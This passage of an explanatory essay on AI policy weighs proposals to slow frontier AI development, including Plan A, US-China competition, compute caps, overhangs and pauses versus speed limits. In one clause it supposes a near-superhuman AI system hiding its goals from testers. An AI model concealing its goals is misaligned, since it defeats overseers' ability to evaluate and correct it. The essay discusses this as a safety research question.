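A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back.

A government can change the result for companies. If it fined each racer 2 points, a company that raced would score at most 2 against a rival that slowed down and 0 against one that raced, so both companies would do better to slow down. This is why the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* appealed to Washington, citing "intense competitive pressure". The US and China face the same dilemma, but no government above them can impose a fine. Plan A would use the threat of destroying chips in place of a fine.

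The payoffs also depend on what the players believe. If the two leaders thought the winner of a race would probably lose control of its own AI, they might prefer slowing down together to winning. Neither would then want to race if it trusted the other to hold back. The AI Futures Project suggests that risk assessments trusted by all companies could help them slow down in steps, with each responding to the others' actions. It also warns that a single company could end the arrangement by racing again.

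1a3orn doubts that China would want Plan A's deal. China already leads the US in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies, and a few bad years in AI may not convince such a confident country that it needs one of the most intrusive agreements in history. 1a3orn also complains that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree. Leaders would hesitate to risk so much of their economies on those terms. Evidence of a dangerous AI project might also consist of disagreement among experts, whereas nuclear powers can detect a missile launch by radar.

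An author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He accepted that the argument for Chinese participation would be much weaker if China caught up. The US might then want a deal more, since the country falling behind has more to gain from one.

That might not be enough for the US and China to agree. A commentator called Yishan thinks China might accept equality with the US in AI, but not an agreement that preserved an American lead. Mowshowitz concedes that if this is right, there is probably no deal both countries could accept, though he adds that many agreements looked impossible until they were urgently needed.

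### How far behind China is

The AI Futures Project thinks the US could slow down for a while without losing its lead, even if China refused to slow down. It puts the American lead in capability at about 4–8 months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies use algorithms discovered in the US and learn from American models, partly by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output). If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

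If these figures are right, Chinese companies would advance at between a third and two-thirds of the current American pace if the US stopped. In the middle of the range, the American lead is six months and the Chinese pace is half the current American one. A complete halt would then use up the lead in 12 months. If American companies slowed to a quarter of their current pace, the lead would last 24 months, and at half pace it would not shrink at all. A speed limit would therefore preserve the lead for much longer than a pause. In practice, Chinese companies would catch up faster than this, because they could keep learning from American models that were still improving, and could automate more of their own research.

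Estimates of the lead vary with the date and the method:

- CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.
- DeepSeek itself put the gap at three to six months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* considers that broadly consistent with estimates of seven months, and thinks the gap may be widening as American companies use AI to develop new models.
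- A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) recounts.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation.

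The gap looks much smaller when measured by performance. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3% and emphasised that a wider group of Chinese developers was now matching DeepSeek's advances. A percentage gap does not translate directly into months, because two models can score almost the same on an easy test and differ greatly on harder work. Comparisons of released models also leave out any models American companies are using privately.

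None of these figures measures how fast China would move if the US slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore separate the Chinese capability that comes from China's own chips, researchers and data from the capability that comes from the US, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models in research. They would focus on preventing distillation, which plausibly contributes a lot and which American companies could do more to stop. The more of China's progress the US could cut off this way, the longer it could sustain a slowdown.

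The AI Futures Project adds that racing may not protect the lead. American companies cannot yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after the US built it. Slowing down while improving security could leave the US further ahead when the lead matters most. If China came close to overtaking the US, American companies could speed up again. That would work only if American officials noticed in time, which would be hard if China kept its strongest models secret.

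China might also choose to slow down. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both governments have expressed concern about the risks of AI. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* cites Xi Jinping's statement that AI must be "secure and controllable" as evidence that China takes security more seriously than the US does, but says it is unclear how China would respond to an American pause. Wanting AI to be controllable would not rule out China also wanting to develop it first.

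### Agreeing in advance on when to slow down

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks Plan A's supporters and critics are talking about different futures. He would side with the critics if he were confident that AI would remain a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A if he were confident that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but he is confident of neither. He also thinks the critics are inconsistent when they call Plan A naive about human cooperation but assume that the arrival of superintelligence will go well without it.

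Buterin had already proposed a "soft pause" that would cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, according to Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*. In response to Plan A, he suggested the two sides agree in advance on events that would make them much more open to a slowdown or pause. His tentative examples were super-pandemics, unemployment above 25%, and something involving killer robots. If enough of these occurred within a set period, both sides would treat that as evidence for the worried side. Both could accept the deal because each expects events to support its own view.

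Until then, Buterin would work on measures that make sense in either future, such as secure hardware, better defences against pandemics and more reliable food supplies. Mowshowitz supports these but doubts they would be enough against superintelligence. The two camps also agree on some policies. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, endorse independent audits, developer transparency, and preventing AI from improving itself without monitoring.

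Mowshowitz likes the idea of triggers but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone would keep it. He says that people have named many red lines for AI over the years, and that companies have quickly crossed them with little hesitation.

Buterin's example triggers could also come too late. If sceptics are right that the economy absorbs AI slowly, unemployment could stay low while AI systems took over research inside the companies that built them. A better trigger would measure that research directly, as Forethought's proposed alarm would. The rule that only older models may help with AI research would tighten automatically as progress accelerated, so it would work like a trigger without anyone having to declare that a red line had been crossed.

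## How much a limit would slow progress, and whether the gain would last

Supporters of a speed limit assume that researchers with less compute or weaker AI tools would find better algorithms more slowly. Only a few studies have examined that assumption, and their findings conflict.

### Whether less compute means slower algorithms

The study by Whitfill and colleagues gives the clearest forecast. Their equation for algorithmic progress, set out earlier, has experimental compute as its only input. They add a second equation for METR's time horizon, Y:

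Y = F(A × C)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute, and F is whatever function turns effective compute into capability. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and R&D compute both grew exponentially at steady rates, with time horizons doubling about every seven months. Given this, the equations imply that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute. If R&D compute had been growing 4× a year and a rule held it to 2×, which is half the growth on a logarithmic scale, time horizons would double every fourteen months instead.

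Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. If the old trend continued, AI would succeed at month-long software tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that level in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

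To check the theory, they plotted time horizon against training compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. If the theory is right, the points should fall on straight lines with the same slope on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after adjusting for models with too little training data for their size. The lines flattened slightly at the top. Including this flattening in the forecast increases the delay to week-long tasks from two years to seven, because each further gain then takes more compute.

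This test supports only half of the argument. It shows that extra training compute raises capability at a fairly steady rate, but not that extra experiments produce better algorithms, which the paper assumes based on economics. When the paper counts human researchers as well as chips, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so leaving people out changes the result little. Leaving out AI researchers matters much more, because their numbers and ability could grow even if the stock of chips did not.

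The same equation gives an idea of what would happen if a government froze research compute at its current level. Algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly. If β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 1, efficiency grows along a straight line:

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + gt)

where g is the growth rate when the freeze begins. Starting from the paper's estimate of 3.5× a year (g ≈ 1.25), efficiency would grow 2.3-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second. After five years it would be about 7 times as high as at the start, against 525 times if the trend had continued. The 3.5× estimate is itself loose, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×.

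### Gains that appear only at scale

Other research suggests that compute drives algorithmic progress more directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. The total was still below a factor of 100 after adding published estimates for improvements the researchers had not tested.

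They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes to see whether the efficiency gap changed with scale. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extended to 2023 training budgets, the trend gives the early Transformer a 352× advantage. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between bigger models and more data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and it also matters more in larger runs. All the changes studied give a combined gain of 3,360×, and these two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

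If this is right, capping the size of training runs would slow algorithmic progress even if researchers could run unlimited small experiments. It would also make some discoveries harder to recognise, because a method that only helps in large runs looks unimpressive in small ones. felipecalerof gives the example of reasoning models, which he thinks would not have worked at the scale of GPT-2 however much compute researchers had spent on the idea.

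The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters and the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion. Small errors in the measured slopes would change the 352× figure considerably. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models and most of the later stages of training. The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes most efficiency gains to many small changes that add up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not help settle the matter because its data had too few models that used similar methods at very different scales.

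Gundlach and colleagues also found that a regulator trying to control the rate of algorithmic progress directly would measure different rates for the same models, depending on which older model it used for comparison. If a series of ever larger models all used the same modern design, their efficiency would appear to grow 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with a plain Transformer.

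### Ideas that need little compute

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence on the other side. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original researchers had used to develop each one. A quarter needed almost no arithmetic, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. Half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

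The original Transformer is on his list. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, each much slower than an H100. The change that Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of a decade's progress would therefore have been well within Barnett's strict hardware cap. The two studies are compatible, because finding a new design can take little compute even if its benefits mostly appear in large models. Together they suggest that a compute cap limits what researchers gain from a good idea more than it limits their ability to find one.

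Counting only published experiments understates how much compute innovation takes, because the totals leave out failed attempts, follow-up work at larger scale, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5× a year. If that growth continued, the typical innovation in this group would need about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap near that level could begin to slow progress.

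Barnett's method also tests whether each idea would fit under a cap, whereas a yearly research budget limits the total compute used. A company with half its present compute could still run almost any experiment on the list, but only about half as many in total. The rate of discovery might fall by less than half if researchers dropped the least promising experiments, or by more than half if they could no longer tell which ideas would work at scale. A shortage of compute might also lead them to develop methods that need less of it, and these methods help secret projects most.

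*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly separates advances that need large amounts of compute from those that do not, and predicts that chip restrictions would slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. It adds that automated research would be especially good at finding advances that need little compute, because a machine can try many small experiments. A compute cap might therefore affect a smaller share of progress as AI takes over more research.

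US export controls are the closest thing to a real-world trial of a limit. Ahmed's report that Chinese models could fall further behind is a forecast, and the controls are only one of the causes it gives. Barnett expected the controls to have little effect on the pace of China's algorithmic research, because the experiments he listed would run on chips China already had. Both could be right. A company short of chips may keep finding better methods and still fall behind because it cannot train or serve large models. If Chinese companies fall further behind, it will be hard to say how much of the delay came from slower algorithmic progress.

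### Whether there is an acceleration to restrain

Some of the proposed rules are meant to restrain an acceleration that may not have started. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

Those findings are compatible. Suppose that writing code takes a quarter of the time in a research project, and AI makes that part five times as fast. The project then takes 80% as long as before, a speed-up of 1.25×. If the researchers spend the time they save waiting for the same chips, even that gain could disappear. So Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of code written by AI is weak evidence about the speed of research as a whole.

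Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is close to what the October report meant by automating parts of the work. AI could be a major factor in recent gains without having made the overall rate much higher, for instance if it made up for ideas getting harder to find. The October finding is better evidence about speed, because it came from an assessment of speed. A company also has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and confident in an interview.

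For what might happen later, the most detailed estimates come from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by Forethought. They imagine that a company has fully automated its AI research, with 30 AI systems in place of each human researcher, every one of them equally able and thinking 30 times as fast. They hold the company's compute fixed from then on and ask how quickly its software would improve. Three quantities determine the answer:

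- the initial speed-up from automation, which they put between 2× and 32× the pace of 2020–24, with a median of 8×;
- the returns to further research, *r*, between 0.4 and 3.6 with a median of 1.2;
- the distance to the physical limits of efficient software, between 6 and 16 factors of ten.

Progress speeds up after the initial jump if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. In the notation used earlier, *r* = λα/β, where α is the share of research output that depends on thinking rather than experiments. Only the thinking part grows as AI improves, because the chips for experiments stay the same. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the last. If λα exceeded β by 0.2, for example, each doubling would take about 87% as long as the one before.

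They ran the model many times with different values. In about 60% of runs, more than three years of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year, and in about 40% it happened within four months. The chance of more than ten years' progress in one year was about 20%. They attribute only half of recent progress to software, so fitting three years of total progress into one year means fitting in six years of software progress. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and do not put much faith in the exact numbers.

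Much depends on whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that they partly can. Whitfill and colleagues' main model assumes that they cannot, which makes a runaway impossible in that model. But the paper's appendix cites estimates for OpenAI of α ≈ 0.67 and λ/β ≈ 0.95. Their product, *r* ≈ 0.64, would mean a jump in speed followed by a gradual slowdown. That value is within Davidson and Houlden's range but well below their median, partly because they adjust the historical evidence upwards to allow for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous.

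If advances in AI do speed up AI research, capability might grow hyperbolically, meaning that the growth rate rises with the level of capability. Genewein and colleagues note that such growth normally runs into obstacles and levels off, but that nobody knows where this would happen for automated AI research, which has only just begun.

The simulation holds compute fixed, so it in effect models a company under a flat cap on research compute, and rapid progress still occurs more often than not. In those cases, freezing compute when full automation arrived would not prevent an explosion. A limit would have to cut research compute sharply or restrict the AI systems doing the research.

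### What the proposed rules might gain

The AI Futures Project ran two of its proposed rules, the 70/25/5 split of compute and the nine-month rule, through its forecasting model. It assumed the split would begin once AI had fully automated software engineering (the Automated Coder milestone), and it counted the safety research as worth another 5% of compute for capability. The baseline uses the median expectations of forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In these projections, fixed compute shares add most of their extra time at relatively low levels of capability. The nine-month rule allows faster progress than the shares do at low levels and slower progress at high ones. The project prefers to have more of the extra time at high levels, because it thinks time is most valuable late in the intelligence explosion, when the risk is higher and AI systems can do more useful safety work.

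A rough estimate of the time the shares might gain uses the relation behind the project's estimates for Plan A, in which research speed is proportional to compute^0.7. For a company with Anthropic's 2025 split between research and customers, the rule would cut the compute that advances capability to about a sixth, counting the side effects of safety research. Research would then run at about 29% of its former speed. If compute stayed constant, the 18-month dangerous period in the project's example would last about 63 months.

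Compute has been growing. If it grew 4× a year with or without the rule, the period would last only about 31 months, because a percentage rule allows more R&D compute as the company's total compute grows. Freezing R&D compute at its starting level, with no initial cut, would extend the period to about 41 months. A modest fixed limit could therefore gain more time than a severe one that rises with the company's compute. Officials could close some of this gap by raising the minimum shares over time, but only if they kept pace with the growth in compute.

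Even a large reduction might leave AI improving faster than it does now. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that automation would initially make software progress 8 times as fast. In that case, the compute shares would at first reduce it to about 2.3 times the pace of 2020–24.

The nine-month rule instead slows the feedback loop. In the 40% of simulations in which three years of progress fit into four months, each new model speeds up work on the next. Under the rule, models finished during those four months could not assist research until long afterwards, so progress in that time would have to come from people, older models and additional chips. The loop could still operate, but each cycle would take at least nine months.

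All of these figures assume that companies obey the limit and don't adapt to it, for example by moving research to methods that need less compute or by getting more out of older models by giving them better tools.

### Why the gain might disappear

A rule that slows AI for a few years may leave in place the means to speed it up again. This is the overhang problem, which Plan A tries to solve by having chips destroyed if its deal collapses. A milder version of the problem affects any temporary limit.

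Genewein and colleagues break the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, chips give about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on chips grows about 2.5×, and algorithms become about 3× as efficient. Together that is 11× a year, which they round down to 10×. If a government bans larger training runs for six months but all three trends continue, a company can train a model with 3.4 times the effective compute of its last one when the ban ends. If the government also stopped research on algorithms, the new model would have 1.9 times the effective compute.

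The size of the overhang therefore depends on which inputs the limit does not restrict. A cap on training runs lets both chips and algorithms accumulate. A cap on R&D compute slows algorithms but not chip production, and a moratorium on data centres does roughly the reverse. Because the value of some methods depends on scale, researchers may learn less during a ban on large runs than the trend suggests, but larger runs after the ban could also show that methods which had looked unpromising in small runs are useful.

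While a limit lasts, an overhang makes it harder to enforce. As chips and algorithms improve, the forbidden level of capability gets cheaper to reach, so more companies and countries can reach it and each has more to gain by cheating. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress as high as 60× a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one in less than three years.

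felipecalerof sees only two ways out once the overhang gets too large. Governments can let capability rise faster, or they can restrict the inputs that keep the overhang growing, at a much higher cost. He also gives reasons why it might grow more slowly than it first appears. Chipmakers improve their products partly by making and selling a lot of them, so five years of weaker demand would slow hardware progress too. AI companies are also already short of compute, and demand would have to fall a long way before chips sat unused. He is not confident about either point, since both depend on how the chip industry would respond.

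### Shifting the curve or stretching it

Delay is worth more at some times than at others. felipecalerof calls the most valuable period a critical window, a range of capability in which AI is not yet dangerous but is close enough to it for preparation to be productive. In the window, safety researchers can study, and get help from, models much like the ones they are worried about. On this view, a limit succeeds if it gives people more time inside the window, and reaching the window later helps little.

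An invented example shows why short pauses do badly by this standard. In it, effective compute grows tenfold a year, and the critical window runs from 1,000 to 10,000 times today's level. With no limit, AI enters the window after 36 months and leaves it after 48. The example compares a six-month pause with a speed limit that halves the pace on a logarithmic scale, to about 3.2× a year. Once a pause ends, progress runs 25% faster than normal on the same scale, to represent the overhang.

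| | Enters window (month) | Leaves window (month) | Months inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| Pause in months 30–36, no overhang | 42 | 54 | 12 |
| Pause in months 30–36, with overhang | 41 | 50 | about 10 |
| Pause in months 42–48, with overhang | 36 | 53 | about 17 |
| Half-speed limit from month 30 | 42 | 66 | 24 |

Without an overhang, the early pause delays the whole curve by six months, and people still get 12 months in the window. With an overhang, they get less, because AI passes through the window during the rebound. An even earlier pause would leave the time in the window unchanged, since the overhang would be gone before the window began. The speed limit stretches the curve and doubles the time in the window.

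The table's comparison is somewhat unfair to pauses, because the limit lasts three years and each pause lasts six months. Length explains much of the difference, and felipecalerof agrees that a slowdown has to last long enough to cover the window. The pause that begins in month 42 also gains almost five months, because it falls inside the window. He objects to that pause because nobody will know where the window is. If officials start a pause a year too early or too late, they may gain nothing, but a long speed limit would probably still cover part of the window.

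The limit in the example also leaves a large overhang. By month 66, AI without a limit would have had about 30 times as much effective compute. If chips and algorithms had kept improving at the old rate, a company that broke the rule could close most of that gap quickly. A limit on research would leave a smaller overhang, since many of the better algorithms would not exist yet. That is a reason to restrict research as well as training, even though research is harder to monitor. Governments could also keep a limit in place until progress had slowed by itself, for example because companies could no longer build or coordinate larger clusters. Progress would then rebound little when the limit was lifted.

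Time in the window helps only if people use it. The longer a company stays there, the more time thieves have to steal its model and criminals have to learn how to misuse models that are already public. Safety researchers may also eventually learn all they can from models at one level and need slightly better ones to make further progress. Unlike a pause, a limit that lets capability rise slowly allows for this.

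### Starting early or late

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin around when the Automated Coder arrives. Some of its members think beginning now would clearly be good on balance, while others think it would be neutral or slightly good. An early start mostly lengthens the wait for the Automated Coder and adds less time to the faster, more dangerous period afterwards.

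This matters most for a country that acts alone. If the US can delay for about a year before China catches up, using that year to slow today's models may leave no time to slow down later. The trade-off is less clear if American companies use the early delay to protect their models from theft, since that could give the US more time to slow down later.

A government that plans to wait until AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone may change its mind before then, or may still be debating whether AI has reached the milestone after it has. Davidson and Houlden's estimates suggest that several years' worth of progress could happen in a few months while a government waited for proof of an explosion. Starting early would also set a precedent and give officials practice.

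felipecalerof sees a case for starting with a weak limit and tightening it as evidence comes in. He also sees a case for waiting, because a government with the power to slow AI might use it when some other tool would work better. The nine-month rule escapes some of this dilemma, because it tightens by itself. A government could adopt it well before full automation, when it costs companies relatively little.

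### When a pause is better

felipecalerof lists several conditions under which he would choose a pause over a speed limit. One is that danger arrives suddenly, so that slightly more capability could turn a safe model into a catastrophic one. Moving slowly towards such a point only delays the accident unless something reveals where it is. A lack of good warning signs is therefore another of his conditions, and the two together make a strong case for stopping well short of any plausible danger.

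He would also favour a pause if preparation were about as productive now as it would be later. The critical-window argument would then be much weaker, because a month gained early would be about as useful as a month gained near the danger. Whether early preparation is as productive probably depends on the kind of preparation. Passing laws, training inspectors and securing data centres do not require more capable models, but testing whether a near-superhuman system is hiding its goals does.

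The last condition is that people need a very long time inside the window. In the example above, staying there for five years would require effective compute to grow no faster than about 1.6× a year, which is close to a pause in practice. felipecalerof sees pausing and slowing as differing only in degree, and thinks the best policy may combine them by slowing down on the way into the window, stopping for a while, then letting capability rise slowly again. If each advance brought a new danger that needed its own preparation, the speed limit might have to be permanent.

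## Slower than what? The dispute over the baseline

Estimating how much time a limit gains requires a forecast of how fast AI would have improved without it. People with different forecasts can agree on what a rule permits and still disagree about whether it slows AI progress.

### One rule, two descriptions

Suppose that over the past year a company's training compute grew 4× and its algorithms became 3.5× as efficient, so its effective compute grew 14×. Next year, its training compute will grow 4× again whether or not the government limits algorithmic progress. Forecasters expect automated research to triple the speed of that progress, which would fit three years of gains into one and make the algorithms 3.5³, or about 43×, as efficient. If the government instead holds algorithmic progress to 1.5 times last year's speed, they will become 3.5^1.5, or about 6.5×, as efficient.

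| | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's pace | 3.5× | 14× | 31 months |
| Forecast without a limit | 43× | 171× | 16 months |
| With the limit | 6.5× | 26× | 25 months |

The limit delays a 1,000-fold gain by nine months relative to the forecast, but the gain still arrives six months sooner than it would at last year's pace. An official could truthfully say that the government had cut next year's gain by 85%, and a critic could truthfully reply that AI would still improve faster than it did last year. A limit would count as a slowdown on both comparisons only if it held algorithmic gains below 3.5×.

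The answer also depends on what people measure. If a chip shortage reduced compute growth to 2×, effective compute would grow 13× under the limit, slightly less than last year. Someone who tracked effective compute would report a slowdown, even though algorithms were improving 1.5 times as fast as before.

Using last year as the baseline is also a choice. On a logarithmic scale, the forecast path in the table is about twice as fast as last year's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is already improving its models at around twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. If its effective compute growth has also doubled, Anthropic is on the forecast path now. In that case, the 26× limit would make its progress slower than it is today but still faster than it was in 2025.

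### Plan A's slow path

Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a ten-year slowdown if its forecast is right. Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he wanted "regular-pace AI research" instead of an intelligence explosion.

The economy in the scenario is much less regular. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, output grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The rest live on a citizen's dividend, which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quoted a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. At 3% a year, the same growth would take about 180 years.

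Few other forecasts of AI's economic effects come close to this, even without a slowdown. In the fastest scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI probably improves itself, companies adopt it quickly for office work, and the economy grows 15% a year, which doubles it in about five years. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports a survey in which the median economist expected 58.3% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% now.

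In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander predicts that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, will complain about the delay under Plan A, but he sees "our slow world as going much faster than they imagine their fast one". He says that if the economist Tyler Cowen wants double-digit growth in the 2030s, Plan A offers triple-digit growth, and if the investor Marc Andreessen wants a cure for cancer by 2050, it offers one by 2035. Without the plan, Alexander expects something more like tiny robots consuming the solar system in 2033.

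He is comparing his own forecast of a slow policy with other people's forecasts of a fast one. Under any single forecast, Plan A is still the slower choice:

| | If superintelligence is near | If AI improves gradually |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Superintelligence around 2030, perhaps with a catastrophe | Double-digit growth in the 2030s, a cancer cure by 2050 |
| Plan A | Triple-digit growth, a cancer cure by 2035 | At best the same growth and the same cure, less the cost of the restrictions |

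Alexander's offer appeals only to people who think superintelligence is both near and dangerous. An accelerationist who expects gradual progress gains nothing from Plan A. One who came to share Alexander's timetable, but expected superintelligence to turn out well, would still prefer no limit.

Alexander concedes that if AI produces only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters one way or the other". A reader of Astral Codex Ten questioned the second claim, because people who regard AI as a normal technology think it calls for quite different preparations. The reader also asked what the plan's downsides would be if progress turned out slower than expected. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, but says in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that adopting the plan would be "a very large mistake" if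 superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

### Too slow and too fast

Mowshowitz lists "still too fast" and "far too slow" together as one of the ten most common criticisms of Plan A. People who think the plan is too slow mostly start from a different baseline. He paraphrases them as saying there is no reason to slow down something "which is already slow enough on its own".

Richard Ngo, who critiqued drafts of the plan, wanted a slower handover of power to AI than the scenario describes. Mowshowitz says he and the plan's authors would prefer that too, but that the question is what people can achieve.

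A commenter in the AI Futures Project's release discussion went much further and proposed stopping work on general-purpose AI as soon as possible, letting a few narrow projects such as drug development continue, and giving the economy 50–100 years to absorb what the models of 2026 can already do. The commenter thinks Plan A leaves too little margin for error before people lose control. The commenter also thinks most people do not want to live in a world transformed by AI, and that even $1 million a year each would not make up for the problems it created.

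Kokotajlo agrees with part of this. He thinks even if AI never advanced beyond its present abilities, over the next 20 years it would change society about as much as the internet did. So on the commenter's path, AI capabilities would stop advancing entirely, but people who use AI at work would still see decades of rapid change.

### Why supporters compare a limit with a forecast

The effect of a policy is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If rents would have risen 10% and a new law holds the rise to 3%, the law has saved tenants money, even though they pay more than they did the year before. A speed limit can work the same way. In the worked example, safety researchers get nine months they would not otherwise have had, and those months are just as useful even though AI is improving faster than it did last year.

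Comparing AI progress with its past pace can make an ineffective rule look effective. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that progress will slow after about 2028 because spending on compute will grow more slowly. If a government introduced a useless speed limit that year, progress would still fall below its earlier pace, and officials could claim success. It would also be a mistake to call a strict limit a failure just because progress kept accelerating under it, since progress might have accelerated more without it.

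Investors also compare a limit with a forecast, because share prices already include the growth they expect. A rule could cost shareholders a fortune even if it let AI advance at a speed nobody had thought possible five years earlier. This is why one participant in the release discussion expected Plan A to begin with a stock-market crash, although the economy in the scenario later grows enormously.

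### The trouble with comparing a limit with a forecast

Nobody can observe how AI would have progressed without a speed limit. If a limit works and no intelligence explosion happens, supporters will say the limit prevented it, and critics will say it was never going to happen. Programmers had the same problem after spending years fixing the millennium bug. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated.

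Whether a limit counts as a slowdown can also depend on which forecast it is compared with. The 26× limit looks severe against a forecast of 171×, but it does nothing against a forecast of 14×, which a sceptic such as Ramez Naam might find more plausible. A company that wanted a weak rule could therefore cite the highest forecast available, because almost any cap looks strict beside it.

Researchers normally estimate what would have happened without a policy by looking at places that did not adopt it. This method would work badly for an American speed limit, because the limit would also slow the Chinese companies that learn from American ones. Anyone who used China as the comparison would therefore underestimate how much the limit had slowed progress.

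If governments capped research compute and let companies trade the right to use it, a high price for that right would show that companies wanted to do more research than the cap allowed. A price near zero would show that the cap was not holding anyone back. The price would indicate how much research companies had given up, but not what they would have discovered or whether those discoveries would have started an intelligence explosion.

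### How the baseline moved in 2026

The forecasts used to define "slow" can change faster than governments can write rules. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them.

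Less than three months later, the forecasts changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

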